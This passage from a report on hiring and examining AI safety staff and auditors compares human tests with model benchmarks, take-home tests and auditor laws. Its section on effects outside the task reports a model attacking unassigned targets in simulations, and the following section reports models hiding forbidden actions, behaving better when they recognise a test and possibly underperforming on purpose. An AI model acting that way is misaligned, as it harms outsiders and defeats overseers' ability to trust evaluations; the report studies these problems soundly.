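Two abilities may occur together in people even if a model has one without the other. A calculator multiplies perfectly and can do little else, but a child's arithmetic mark is some evidence of how she will cope with physics. Similarly, a model may list the consequences of a decision fluently because its training text contained many similar lists, while a person may have learned to list them by dealing with them. Model results can therefore show that a high score does not require a certain ability, but an employer needs scores from people to find out whether high scorers usually have it.

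### Models on script concordance tests

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, collected 750 script concordance questions from ten medical data sets and gave them to four models. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). The published version covers ten models, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises it. A dash in the table marks a score missing from the source.

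| Model | Preprint (%) | Published version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8 | – |
| o1-preview | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 55.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | – | 52.1 |

These scores are much lower than the same models get on multiple-choice medical examinations, but the percentages are not directly comparable. A perfect candidate scores 100 per cent on a multiple-choice paper, whereas even the experts who set the key for a script concordance test lose marks whenever they disagree with the majority. In the earlier example with three facts about the isolation request, the ten panel members would average about 82 per cent under their own key.

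The comparison with clinicians avoids this problem. The models matched or beat students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was built to reason at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o, although it usually does better on medical benchmarks. Script concordance questions apparently require something that the other benchmarks do not.

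Script concordance tests may partly measure a habit of answering moderately. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence. But the scoring also penalises extreme answers from people who know in which direction each fact should shift their judgement, so a model could lose marks without misreading any of the facts.

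Extreme answers are still a fault in a doctor, since someone who treats a weak sign as decisive may stop looking for other explanations. Examiners could score direction and strength separately, so they can tell when a candidate with a low total got every direction right.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that partly does this. It compares eight models' ratings with those agreed by physicians on 787 questions in the script concordance style, written from 194 real emergency-room cases. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises a complete reversal, such as +2 instead of −2, four times as heavily as an answer one step away. Seven of the models scored between 0.65 and 0.69. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 with or without extended reasoning. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was significantly worse than the ordinary version at keeping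 the possible diagnoses in the right order.

The physicians didn't agree very well either. Two of them working independently gave exactly the same rating only 52.6 per cent of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.77, while the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed ranking. Because so few physicians produced the answer key, some of the models' errors may be defensible opinions.

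When Mehandru and colleagues also showed the models the physicians' reasons for each rating, GPT-5.2's agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.80. This resembles the later steps of the oral examination on the isolation request, in which the examiner supplies a fact and asks what it changes. Some of the reasons nearly revealed the answer, for example by naming the least likely diagnosis. The improvement shows only that the model could use a point once someone had made it.

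When GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning received all the evidence at once and chose from five diagnoses, as in a multiple-choice examination, it was right in 61.9 per cent of cases. When it worked through the same evidence step by step, it was right in 70.1 per cent. Seven of the eight models tested did better step by step. This is evidence against the idea that models can recall facts but cannot weigh them. The gap between formats therefore isn't the same in every test, and it probably depends on how designers build and score each one.

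Newer script concordance results are scarce. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the 750 public questions among its 30 medical benchmarks, but its leading models date from late 2025, as do the newest in *ER-Reason*. The closest evidence on models from 2026 comes from a different kind of test, *AcuityBench* (2026), which measures how well models judge the urgency of a patient's case. Pooling up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a spread of answers closer to the experts' than any single model's. The pooled answers still showed far more certainty than the experts' and leaned towards calling cases urgent. Overconfidence had therefore not disappeared by the spring of 2026, but current models may no longer rank below senior residents on script concordance tests.

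### Full marks for listing connections

OpenAI's o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on script concordance questions but got top marks for systems thinking. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (Latif, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the Abeesee and Lake Urmia cases. It also answered four questions from a biology test for middle-school pupils, all correctly. Far stronger models have since replaced o1-preview, so these results matter now for what they imply about the tests. The table compares them with undergraduates' averages.

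| Score | o1-preview | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Abeesee, all seven qualities (of 21) | 21 | 11.1 |
| Abeesee, unintended consequences (of 3) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Lake Urmia, variables | 20.5 | 10.95 |
| Lake Urmia, causal links | 22 | 9.2 |
| Lake Urmia, feedback loops | 3 | 0.2 |
| Lake Urmia, total | 45.5 | 20.1 |

o1-preview took 52 seconds to answer the Abeesee item and 18 to answer the Lake Urmia one. The researchers ran each item only once, and both cases were in print before OpenAI trained the model, so its training data may have included discussions of them. The researchers also calculated its Lake Urmia score of 45.5 without the original limit of ten points per count. About half of those points came from variables and links beyond the tenth. With the limit, the model would have scored 23 out of 30, compared with an average of 14.2 for the graduate students whom other researchers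 scored that way.

The three feedback loops are harder to dismiss, since hardly any students described even one. But neither marking guide requires an answer to say which connection matters most, so a model can get full marks by writing fluent, well-organised lists.

Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and others in which doctors wrote five difficult cases and 184 weighted marking criteria. Leading models met 80 to 90 per cent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 per cent of those essential to safety. An unweighted checklist would have hidden this gap. Essential criteria may also be harder to think of, so the gap doesn't prove that the models had their priorities wrong.

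A scoring rule can also affect whether people or models seem to judge better. The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that marking guides which reward long lists favour AI most when there is little information to narrow the list. However, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models did worst at the early stage, when they had to name the possible diagnoses from incomplete information. Both could be right, because the hospital group compared stages of the same cases, while the blogger was discussing a comparison between a model and physicians. Physicians may find the early stage even harder than models do, or the studies may reward long lists differently.

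Jiang and colleagues recommend weighting the criteria for each case and capping the total for anyone who misses an essential one. On the isolation request, examiners could cap the score at 7 of the 14 marks for a candidate who never finds anyone relying on the sealed network. Good answers about timetables and reversibility could not then make up for the omission. The rule depends on choosing the right essential criteria, so examiners should fix them before seeing any answers.

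Candidates who take a systems-thinking test at home might be able to pass it in under a minute with a free chatbot, which is a more immediate problem for employers.

### Benchmarks as measures

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues published *Measuring What Matters*, in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something whose definition is vague or disputed, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Without such tests, one model can easily rank above another because of luck rather than ability.

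The errors in individual benchmarks are often mundane. Warner and colleagues found that ordinary scoring software marked some correct answers wrong because the model had written a sentence instead of a letter, so they rewrote the software to accept either. They also shuffled the answer options between runs. On one set of 100 questions, Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 percentage points when the order changed, but by only 2 when it stayed the same. Part of its score on a single run therefore depended on the position of the right answer.

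Employers can copy both checks at almost no cost. They can have someone reread a sample of the answers that the software rejected, and they can print the test with the options in two different orders.

Relevance to real work is harder to check. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) say in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that multiple-choice medical benchmarks measure factual recall more than usefulness in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Alaa and others in which models' success on examination questions only weakly predicted their success on real cases, and the ranking of the models could reverse between the two. The hiring studies could not show such reversals between ordinary work and rare decisions, because nobody had measured the rare decisions. Researchers can look for these reversals in models, though finding one among a few models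 would not prove that the same happens among people.

Scoring the explanation as well as the answer only partly helps. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) warn that a score describes a model's response, and that its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. They have not yet tested their rubric. People also give tidy reasons for decisions they reached in some other way, so an oral examiner faces a milder version of this problem. A more direct check is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the decision changes, as the second version of the isolation request does.

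### Safety scores that follow capability

A test of safety may add little to a test of general ability. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024), using dozens of models:

1. They collected each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. From these they calculated one general capability score per model, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible.
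3. They correlated the capability score with each model's score on a safety benchmark.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, at around 0.8 for some tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark by releasing a bigger model and call that progress on safety. Scores on other benchmarks had little relation to capability, or got worse as it rose.

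Two measures of the same quality can give different results, depending on how they are scored. The study includes two measures of calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score followed capability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not. McKinney and colleagues explain that the Brier score also reflects the ability to tell cases apart, so a more capable model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

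The study applies incremental validity to machines, and there are two reasonable replies to it. First, a benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods, which helps users even if it took no safety research. Second, companies that build capable models may also spend more on safety training, in which case the correlation would partly reflect the companies rather than the test.

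*Safetywashing* also compares models of very different ability, which raises correlations in the same way that range restriction lowers them. If a safety benchmark correlates at 0.80 with capability across all models, the formula for range restriction gives a correlation of only 0.41 among leading models with a third of that spread in capability. A benchmark that mostly measures capability across the whole market could therefore still distinguish between the few models that a buyer is considering. An employer's shortlist is similar, since everyone on it has already passed several stages of selection.

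An employer can run the equivalent study for safety staff by giving candidates both the new test and a knowledge test, then comparing the correlation between the scores with the highest value that the two tests' reliabilities allow. If the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, that maximum is about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.70 would mean that, apart from noise, the new test ranks people almost exactly as the knowledge test does. A correlation of 0.35 would mean that the new test measures something else, though not necessarily judgement.

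### Effects outside the assigned task

Most benchmarks score only a model's answers. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that this misses harm that arises from interactions between the parts of a system. An AI product usually combines a model with other components, such as databases, content filters, stored user preferences and instructions from the company that deploys it. Different organisations control these components, and each sees little beyond its own. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to mean the way each component's output changes what the next one does.

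Their example is a company's chatbot for employees' mental health:

1. An employee writes that she is feeling overwhelmed.
2. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
3. An outside service reads the combined text and classifies it as a crisis.
4. That classification triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the model with the rest of the text.
5. The model writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report on her.

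Each component may have worked as its designers intended. A test of the model alone would probably show that its reply was appropriate to the plan it received. A test of the whole product would reveal the unwanted report, but not which combination of parts caused it.

Neumann and Singh give three reasons why such effects are hard to trace. Components influence one another in ways that nobody can separate afterwards. Each organisation sees only its own part, and publishing the model's inner workings doesn't reveal what the other parts do. The route can also change during use, for example when an AI agent picks its own tools. They therefore want auditors to examine combinations of components as well as test models.

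The argument about what current tests miss is persuasive but conceptual, and the chatbot is an illustration rather than a measured case. The obvious difficulty is the number of combinations to test. Five components with three settings each can combine in 243 ways, and real products have many more. An auditor has to decide which few combinations could do harm. That decision requires systems-level judgement, so the proposal would make it more important to choose auditors well.

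An evaluation can at least record what a model does outside its task. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in September 2026 with an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs took place in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off, so the rates do not describe what the public version does.

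A score based only on completing the assigned task would not have shown this difference. Examiners testing people can make a similar record in the two-hour exercise on the isolation request by logging every change a candidate makes to the work of the second team or the monitoring staff. They will still miss any effect they didn't think to simulate.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in a simulation if something suggests that the situation isn't real. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about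 83 times in 100. People would do so about 92 times in 100, though newer models may well have caught up.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied models that sometimes took forbidden actions and hid them. The models wrote out their reasoning, which sometimes mentioned that the situation might be a test. These hidden actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they removed that awareness. A low rate of misconduct in a test may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

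Safety staff also behave at their best in a simulator, but they always know they are being tested, so this knowledge affects all of them, though not equally. A model, however, may recognise one scenario as a test and not the next, and a better model may recognise more of them. The better model could then look safer than its predecessor even if it behaves no differently in real use.

Human candidates also nearly always want a high mark, whereas a model that has learned to avoid restrictions might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. A model may behave differently in a test because it has learned from its training text how an assistant being tested usually acts, so the change doesn't show that it fears being caught, as a candidate might.

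Mistaking a real situation for a test can be just as harmful. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the model was told that it had no internet access, which gave it reason to treat real organisations' computers as part of the exercise. Similarly, people who have frequent drills may mistake a real alarm for another drill.

Researchers can run a model thousands of times, with and without the clues that reveal a test, and measure how its behaviour changes. An employer can't make a candidate forget that they are taking a test. The nearest equivalent is an unannounced exercise during ordinary work, like the fake phishing emails that many companies send their staff. An unannounced version of the isolation request would be risky, because an evaluation lead who believed the message might open a real network.

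## Selecting and approving people for AI safety work

AI safety organisations mostly hire people whom a trusted colleague has already seen at work. MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering the field, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that direct collaboration, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, mattered far more than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations look for people who need little supervision and feel they can't risk a bad hire.

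MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, one person did all the interviews and analysis, and fewer interviews covered governance jobs. MATS also trains people these employers hire, so it has an interest in the finding that fellowships are a crucial route into the field. The interviews are decent evidence of what employers believe works, but hiring managers can't know how the candidates they rejected would have performed.

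MATS describes research taste, the ability to pick promising projects and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Research taste is different from systems-level judgement, because a researcher can choose excellent projects and still run them on a shared network without telling its other users.

Engineers who build safety measures into a company's products need to judge how a change affects the whole system. A change that reduces harmful answers may also make the model worse at coding or following instructions, and the engineers have to reduce the harm without damaging those abilities. AI companies fill many of these jobs with their own engineers, which is sensible because they already know the systems. However, people who have worked on a system for years may share its builders' assumptions about it.

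### What a referee has seen

Unlike an examiner, a referee has watched the candidate do ordinary, ungraded work for months. If a decision with distant effects came up in that time, the referee may know how the candidate handled it.

But referees usually see only what a supervisor sees, so a reference can miss the same hidden consequences as a supervisor's rating. Referees also differ in how freely they praise people, and one complaint in the MATS interviews is that every professor calls their students brilliant. Employers therefore prefer a calibrated reference from someone whose standards they know. An employer who has hired several people on a referee's recommendation can judge what that referee means by "excellent".

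Some organisations suggested a standard form on which mentors would rate research taste, speed, communication and independence, among other things. This would make references easier to compare, but none of those four qualities covers effects on other people's work. An employer could add a question that asks for a specific example, such as "Describe a time when the candidate changed something that other teams relied on. Whom did the candidate tell, and when?" The best person to ask may be someone who depended on the candidate's work, such as a member of the monitoring staff, because the supervisor may never have heard about any problems it caused.

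There is little evidence on how well references predict performance in this field. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of hiring research gave reference checks a validity of 0.26, about half its figure for structured interviews. An endorsement from a trusted colleague may well predict performance better than an ordinary reference from a former employer.

Even very good references have a drawback, because most applicants don't have them. Suppose that 100 people apply for a job, that 20 of them have worked with someone the employer trusts, and that those 20 are as able on average as the other 80. The highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If trusted references have a validity of 0.50 (an invented figure), the applicant with the best reference will therefore perform on average 0.93 standard deviations above the typical applicant (0.50 × 1.87). The highest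 of 100 scores lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so a test that all 100 can take would find someone equally good with a validity of only 0.37 (0.93 ÷ 2.51). Structured interviews and knowledge tests have validities close to or slightly above that, at least for ordinary job performance. The employer can also test everyone and then take up references for the few with the best scores.

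Selecting people through a network may shut out some of the most useful applicants. For example, a shift supervisor from a nuclear plant may have spent fifteen years deciding when a team can safely remove a barrier that other teams rely on, but she is unlikely to have a reference from a known AI safety researcher. People who trained in the same few fellowships may have picked up the same blind spots, and their referees probably share them.

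### A month of work

A work trial is a paid period of real work used to decide whether to hire someone. Organisations told MATS that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some also suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. The two views are compatible if the trial removes supervision, although MATS calls the second one paradoxical. A mentor who catches a fellow's mistakes every week also hides them from anyone judging the fellow's work, so a month of working alone might reveal more about independence than three months with a mentor.

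A month-long trial can show colleagues a candidate's habits, such as whether she asks who else uses a shared tool before changing it, writes handover notes the next person can follow, and reports her own mistakes. She knows they are assessing her, but few people can keep up their best behaviour for four weeks, so a trial probably comes closer to her usual performance than a two-hour exercise does.

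A month-long trial seldom includes a serious decision. Suppose an evaluation lead approves twelve network changes a year, and three of them affect somebody she hasn't been told about. If these three arise at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a four-week trial is about 21 per cent (1 − e^(−3 × 4/52)). In three months it is about 53 per cent. Even then, a single case would be weak evidence, and its effects might appear only after the trial has ended, in another team's results.

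Because these cases are rare, employers can add their own. They could tell the candidate on the first day that a few of the requests she receives will be exercises, without saying which, and then send her two or three versions of the isolation request during the month. This is much safer than surprising a serving evaluation lead, since a candidate on trial has no authority to open a real network. Because the exercises would be mixed in with her other work, the employer would also learn whether she looks for hidden effects when she is busy.

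Trials exclude people too. Someone with a job, a mortgage and small children can't easily leave for four weeks on the chance of an offer, and a foreign candidate may not have the right to work in the country. Employers could offer part-time or remote trials, though they would learn less about the candidate.

### Take-home tests and strong models

Technical employers have long used take-home tests to find good people who lack connections. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Tristan Hume describes one he designed at Anthropic for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster. The test therefore measured technical skill rather than judgement about safety. But the paper is a rare first-hand account of a hiring stage at an AI company, and any employer who lets candidates work at home now has the same problem of making its tests resistant to AI.

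At the end of 2023, Anthropic had more promising applicants than it could put through its standard interviews. Hume spent two weeks building a simulated computer chip and a slow program to run on it. Candidates had four hours to make the program faster, and were scored on the number of steps the chip needed to run it. Anthropic normally asks people to do take-home tests without AI, but Hume allowed AI on this one because engineers use it at work.

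More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, once hired, soon worked around a software fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs. These are anecdotes, and Hume doesn't compare the scores of everyone Anthropic hired with their later performance. The anecdotes do suggest that an open test can find people whom a search relying on references would miss.

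Anthropic's own models then caught up with the candidates:

| Model | Result on the test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to the model |
| Claude Opus 4 | Beat almost every human solution produced within four hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On a harder, two-hour version, passed in under an hour and matched the best human score by the end |

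Hume considered banning candidates from using AI, but thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted them to work as they would on the job. He also rejected requiring candidates to do much better than the model alone. People typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then the model is so far ahead that they might do best to just watch it.

Hume's first replacement was a tricky problem from his own work. Opus 4.5 solved it when he gave it more time to think, probably because many engineers have written about similar problems. His second was a set of puzzles in a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language. The model failed the first puzzle he tried, and colleagues confirmed that people could still beat the model. Early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work. But the test no longer resembles the job, and Hume wondered how long it would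 remain useful, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Strong models make a take-home test less valid even when only some candidates use them. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.33, half the candidates secretly hand in a model's answer, and that answer beats 98 per cent of unaided ones. If the choice to cheat is unrelated to ability, the validity drops to about 0.13 (0.33 × √0.5 ÷ √3). The effect on the shortlist is even worse. Among 100 candidates, the top ten would include about one person who worked alone, and the other nine would be a random selection from the fifty who used the model.

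The parts of the job that models have not yet taken over are harder to test. Hume lists difficult debugging, designing whole systems and working out how to check that a system is correct, and finds these hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. MATS's interviewees report that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

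An examiner can test this by giving the candidate an AI's work to check. In the isolation request, the candidate could receive the engineer's message, a telephone and a well-written AI memo that recommends opening one connection for two days. The memo is right that the offline licence won't arrive until Thursday, but wrong that the monitoring staff will notice any misuse, because they treat outside traffic as a sensor fault. The candidate may use any AI tool. It can suggest that she check the claim about the monitoring staff, but only the people playing them know the answer, so she has to ring them.

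Hume's account suggests that hints can make such a test too easy. Opus 4.5 at first stopped improving its solution because it concluded, as most people do, that it had reached the limit of the chip's memory. It found the trick after Hume told it how low the score could go. Similarly, telling a candidate that "one claim in this memo is wrong" gives away most of the answer. The examiner should ask only for a decision and include some memos with nothing wrong in them.

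### What the law requires of auditors

Governments have begun to regulate the people who check AI companies from outside. California passed two laws on this in September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 (final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of an AI system's compliance with state law.

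To register, an auditor gives the state its business details, a description of its services in up to 500 words, a list of the laws it audits against, and any certificates it holds. It must also supply its operating procedure, naming the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. No one has to take an exam, and the register will carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

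The law's main rule on competence is that the people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary". Letting a team pool its expertise is reasonable, since few people understand both accounting controls and model training, but systems-level judgement is harder to pool. On an audit of the isolation request, one member could check the firewall and another the monitoring procedure, and both could find their part in order. The danger comes from the combination, which no one on a team of specialists may be responsible for assessing.

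Licensed accountants get an easier route because the law treats them as meeting its rules on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. They have passed demanding examinations, but these test accountancy rather than AI safety.

One part of the law does bear on judgement, because it requires auditors to describe the limits of every report, including anything within its scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence. Auditors have to notice a gap before they can describe it, so these passages could later help a regulator tell careful auditors from careless ones.

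Senate Bill 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) sets up a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation. A state agency must publish the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. It must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and employs people with "sufficient technical expertise". Applicants submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The bill doesn't mention an examination, though the agency could presumably include one in its criteria.

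An earlier version of the bill came closer to covering systems-level judgement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, shows that in June the bill would have required the state to consider whether an applicant could identify "reasonably foreseeable risks" from the development, use or misuse of a system. The final law refers only to assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model".

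Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Cooley, auditors must have appropriate expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. Neither Cooley nor the Californian committee mentions any examination of these people in its summary of the law.

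Cooley also notes that AI audits, unlike ordinary compliance audits, involve substantiating complex judgements about catastrophic risk and decisions to deploy a model. Illinois therefore requires auditors to assess other people's judgement, although there is no set way to establish whether the auditors' own judgement is sound.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight of them to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The bodies that certify some of these systems must have enough staff with relevant knowledge and experience. The Act lets the companies and bodies decide how to establish competence, so one company might accept a course certificate while another holds an examination.

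All of these laws allow a weak auditor who is honest and well documented. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, examines every reactor operator in person before issuing a licence.

### Certificates in AI governance and audit

Professional associations already sell certificates in this area. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance, which covers laws, risk frameworks and the stages of developing and using an AI system. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers one in AI audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Both use multiple-choice exams.

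Such a certificate is reasonable evidence that the holder knows the vocabulary, the main rules and the usual controls, but weak evidence of anything more. Certification tests predict job performance poorly, and multiple-choice questions don't show whether candidates would think of the right response unaided.

Auditors who register in California will have to list any certificates they hold, but they won't be required to hold any. If clients use these lists to rank auditors, auditors will have a reason to collect certificates, and the register may end up rewarding skill at multiple-choice exams.

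### Whether to have a common examination

Several groups want some form of certification or licence, though nobody quoted in the Californian debate proposes a common examination of judgement. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed AB 1405 partly because auditors lacked certification. They call for auditors whose certification demonstrates their expertise, and who are bound by clear standards and accountable for misconduct, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic has proposed that governments explore licensing evaluators. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, supported SB 813 as a way to have accredited experts verify AI systems. Under a draft federal bill, a national centre would license audit organisations and set their qualifications.

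Some of these groups have interests of their own. The Chamber's members would have to pay for audits, and demanding certificates that hardly exist yet is also a way to postpone those audits. Anthropic would be among the companies that licensed evaluators examine.

A common examination would have benefits beyond auditing. A shift supervisor with no connections could take it once to show her ability, and every employer in the field could use the result. Candidates would therefore spend less time repeating similar tests. Small organisations could use cases and trained examiners that they could not afford alone.

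The main argument against an examination is that it needs an answer key, and the field may not agree on the answers. The same four business groups describe AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and without comprehensive standards for procedures or auditors. The Chamber separately objected to a proposed seven-member state commission on AI standards, which the final law dropped. It argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and the other fields that use AI, and that established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts over many years. According to the committee's *AB 1405*, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had raised a similar concern in 2025, telling legislators that the industry was still developing. Anthropic argued in 2024 that it wasn't obvious which standards would be effective and that the way to find out was to try some.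 It has since called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models.

These objections are about standards for auditing AI systems, but they also apply with some force to examining people. Two capable evaluation leads could disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and an examiner who marked one of them wrong would only be enforcing an opinion. Candidates would find that opinion much harder to avoid in a national examination than in one employer's test. A national examination would also fix the answers in print while explanations of the 2026 incidents were still changing.

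However, the disagreement is probably narrower than it looks. Experts who would decide the isolation request differently could still agree that the second team must hear about the change before Wednesday, and that the monitoring staff must stop dismissing outside traffic. Examiners could score only those points. A few organisations could measure the agreement by giving the same ten cases to their own experts and comparing the answers before anyone discusses them. This would take a few days of staff time. If the experts disagreed even about who needs a warning, the field would not be ready for a common examination.

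## Assembling the examination and checking that it works

A company can examine its own staff without waiting for the field to agree on a common examination. The example examination below is for an AI company's evaluation lead, the person who receives the isolation request. Nobody has used it, and its candidates, marks and staff times are invented.

### A model examination for an evaluation lead

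| Part | What the candidate does | Staff time per candidate | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Answers 40 multiple-choice questions in an hour | 3 minutes (one invigilator for 20 people) | Candidates must pass it to go on |
| Eight oral cases | Discusses each case for 15 minutes with a different examiner | 2.5 hours, including a second marking of two recordings | One total, with its own pass mark |
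| Observed exercise | Does two hours of ordinary office work that includes two requests to relax a network's isolation | 8 hours (one examiner and three role players) | Critical tasks, plus a mark for any harm done by refusing |

A candidate who takes all three parts needs about ten and a half hours of staff time, so the part that needs the least comes first. If 40 people apply, 24 pass the knowledge test and the best eight on the orals go on to the exercise, the company uses about 126 hours of staff time (2 for the test, 60 for the orals and 64 for the exercise). It would use 422 if everyone took all three parts. Writing the cases and training the examiners could easily take several weeks more.

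In *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who test health professionals, Cook and Hatala (2016) borrow a rule from medicine that you shouldn't order a test if the result won't change what you do. If the company would hire all eight finalists regardless of how they did in the exercise, it should skip the exercise and save the 64 hours.

Thirty of the knowledge questions cover networks, test design, statistics and the company's own rules. The other ten check for mistaken beliefs that would make a good decision impossible, such as the belief that blocking incoming connections stops a model from reaching outside computers. These ten have their own pass mark.

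The orals carry most of the weight because examiners can hold facts back, and because eight cases fit into two hours. If one case has a reliability of 0.30, eight give 0.77 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If one case has a reliability of a third, they give 0.80. The plan of cases looks like this:

| Case | Request or event | What the candidate has to find out | Sound course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A monitoring tool flags messages between AI agents in a hacking test | Another team saw the same messages last month | Pause the run |
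| Restart | Engineers have repaired a weakness and want to resume tests | The repair also cut off the logs that the monitoring staff read | Wait |
| Old tasks | A contractor offers to reuse last month's test tasks | The training team has since trained the model on them | Ask for new tasks |
| Storage | An engineer wants to delete old test records | Only those records could show that a test harmed an outsider | Keep them |
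| Summary | A manager wants to cut a warning from a one-page report | The release committee reads a missing warning as a clean result | Keep the warning |
| Filter | A contractor wants to turn off a safety filter on one server | Nobody else uses the server, and the public product has its own filter | Approve |
| Late change | An engineer wants to update shared machines the day before a run | The other users have already tested the update | Approve |
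| Odd result | A colleague wants to stop a run because of one strange score | The cause is known and harmless, and the committee has no other evidence on this risk | Carry on |

In the last three cases the alarming feature is harmless, so a candidate who objects to everything will do badly on them. Examiners mark every case using the seven-part guide from the isolation request, which gives no marks for the decision itself. Each case is worth up to 14 marks, and examiners convert the total out of 112 to a percentage.

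The exercise contains both versions of the isolation request, which come from different contractors and concern different networks. It is the only part in which candidates must notice a problem among other work, but it is in effect a single case. A candidate who does well on the orals but misses a critical task should therefore get a second exercise, with different facts, before the company rejects them.

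### Whether knowledge can make up for poor judgement

The company could add the knowledge and oral marks together, or require a pass on each. Testing specialists call the first rule compensatory and the second conjunctive. Suppose the pass marks are 75 for knowledge and 58 for the orals, so the pass mark for the sum is 133.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Orals | Sum | Result on the sum | Result on separate marks |
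|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 42 | 137 | Pass | Fail |
| Q | 78 | 61 | 139 | Pass | Pass |
| R | 68 | 80 | 148 | Pass | Fail |

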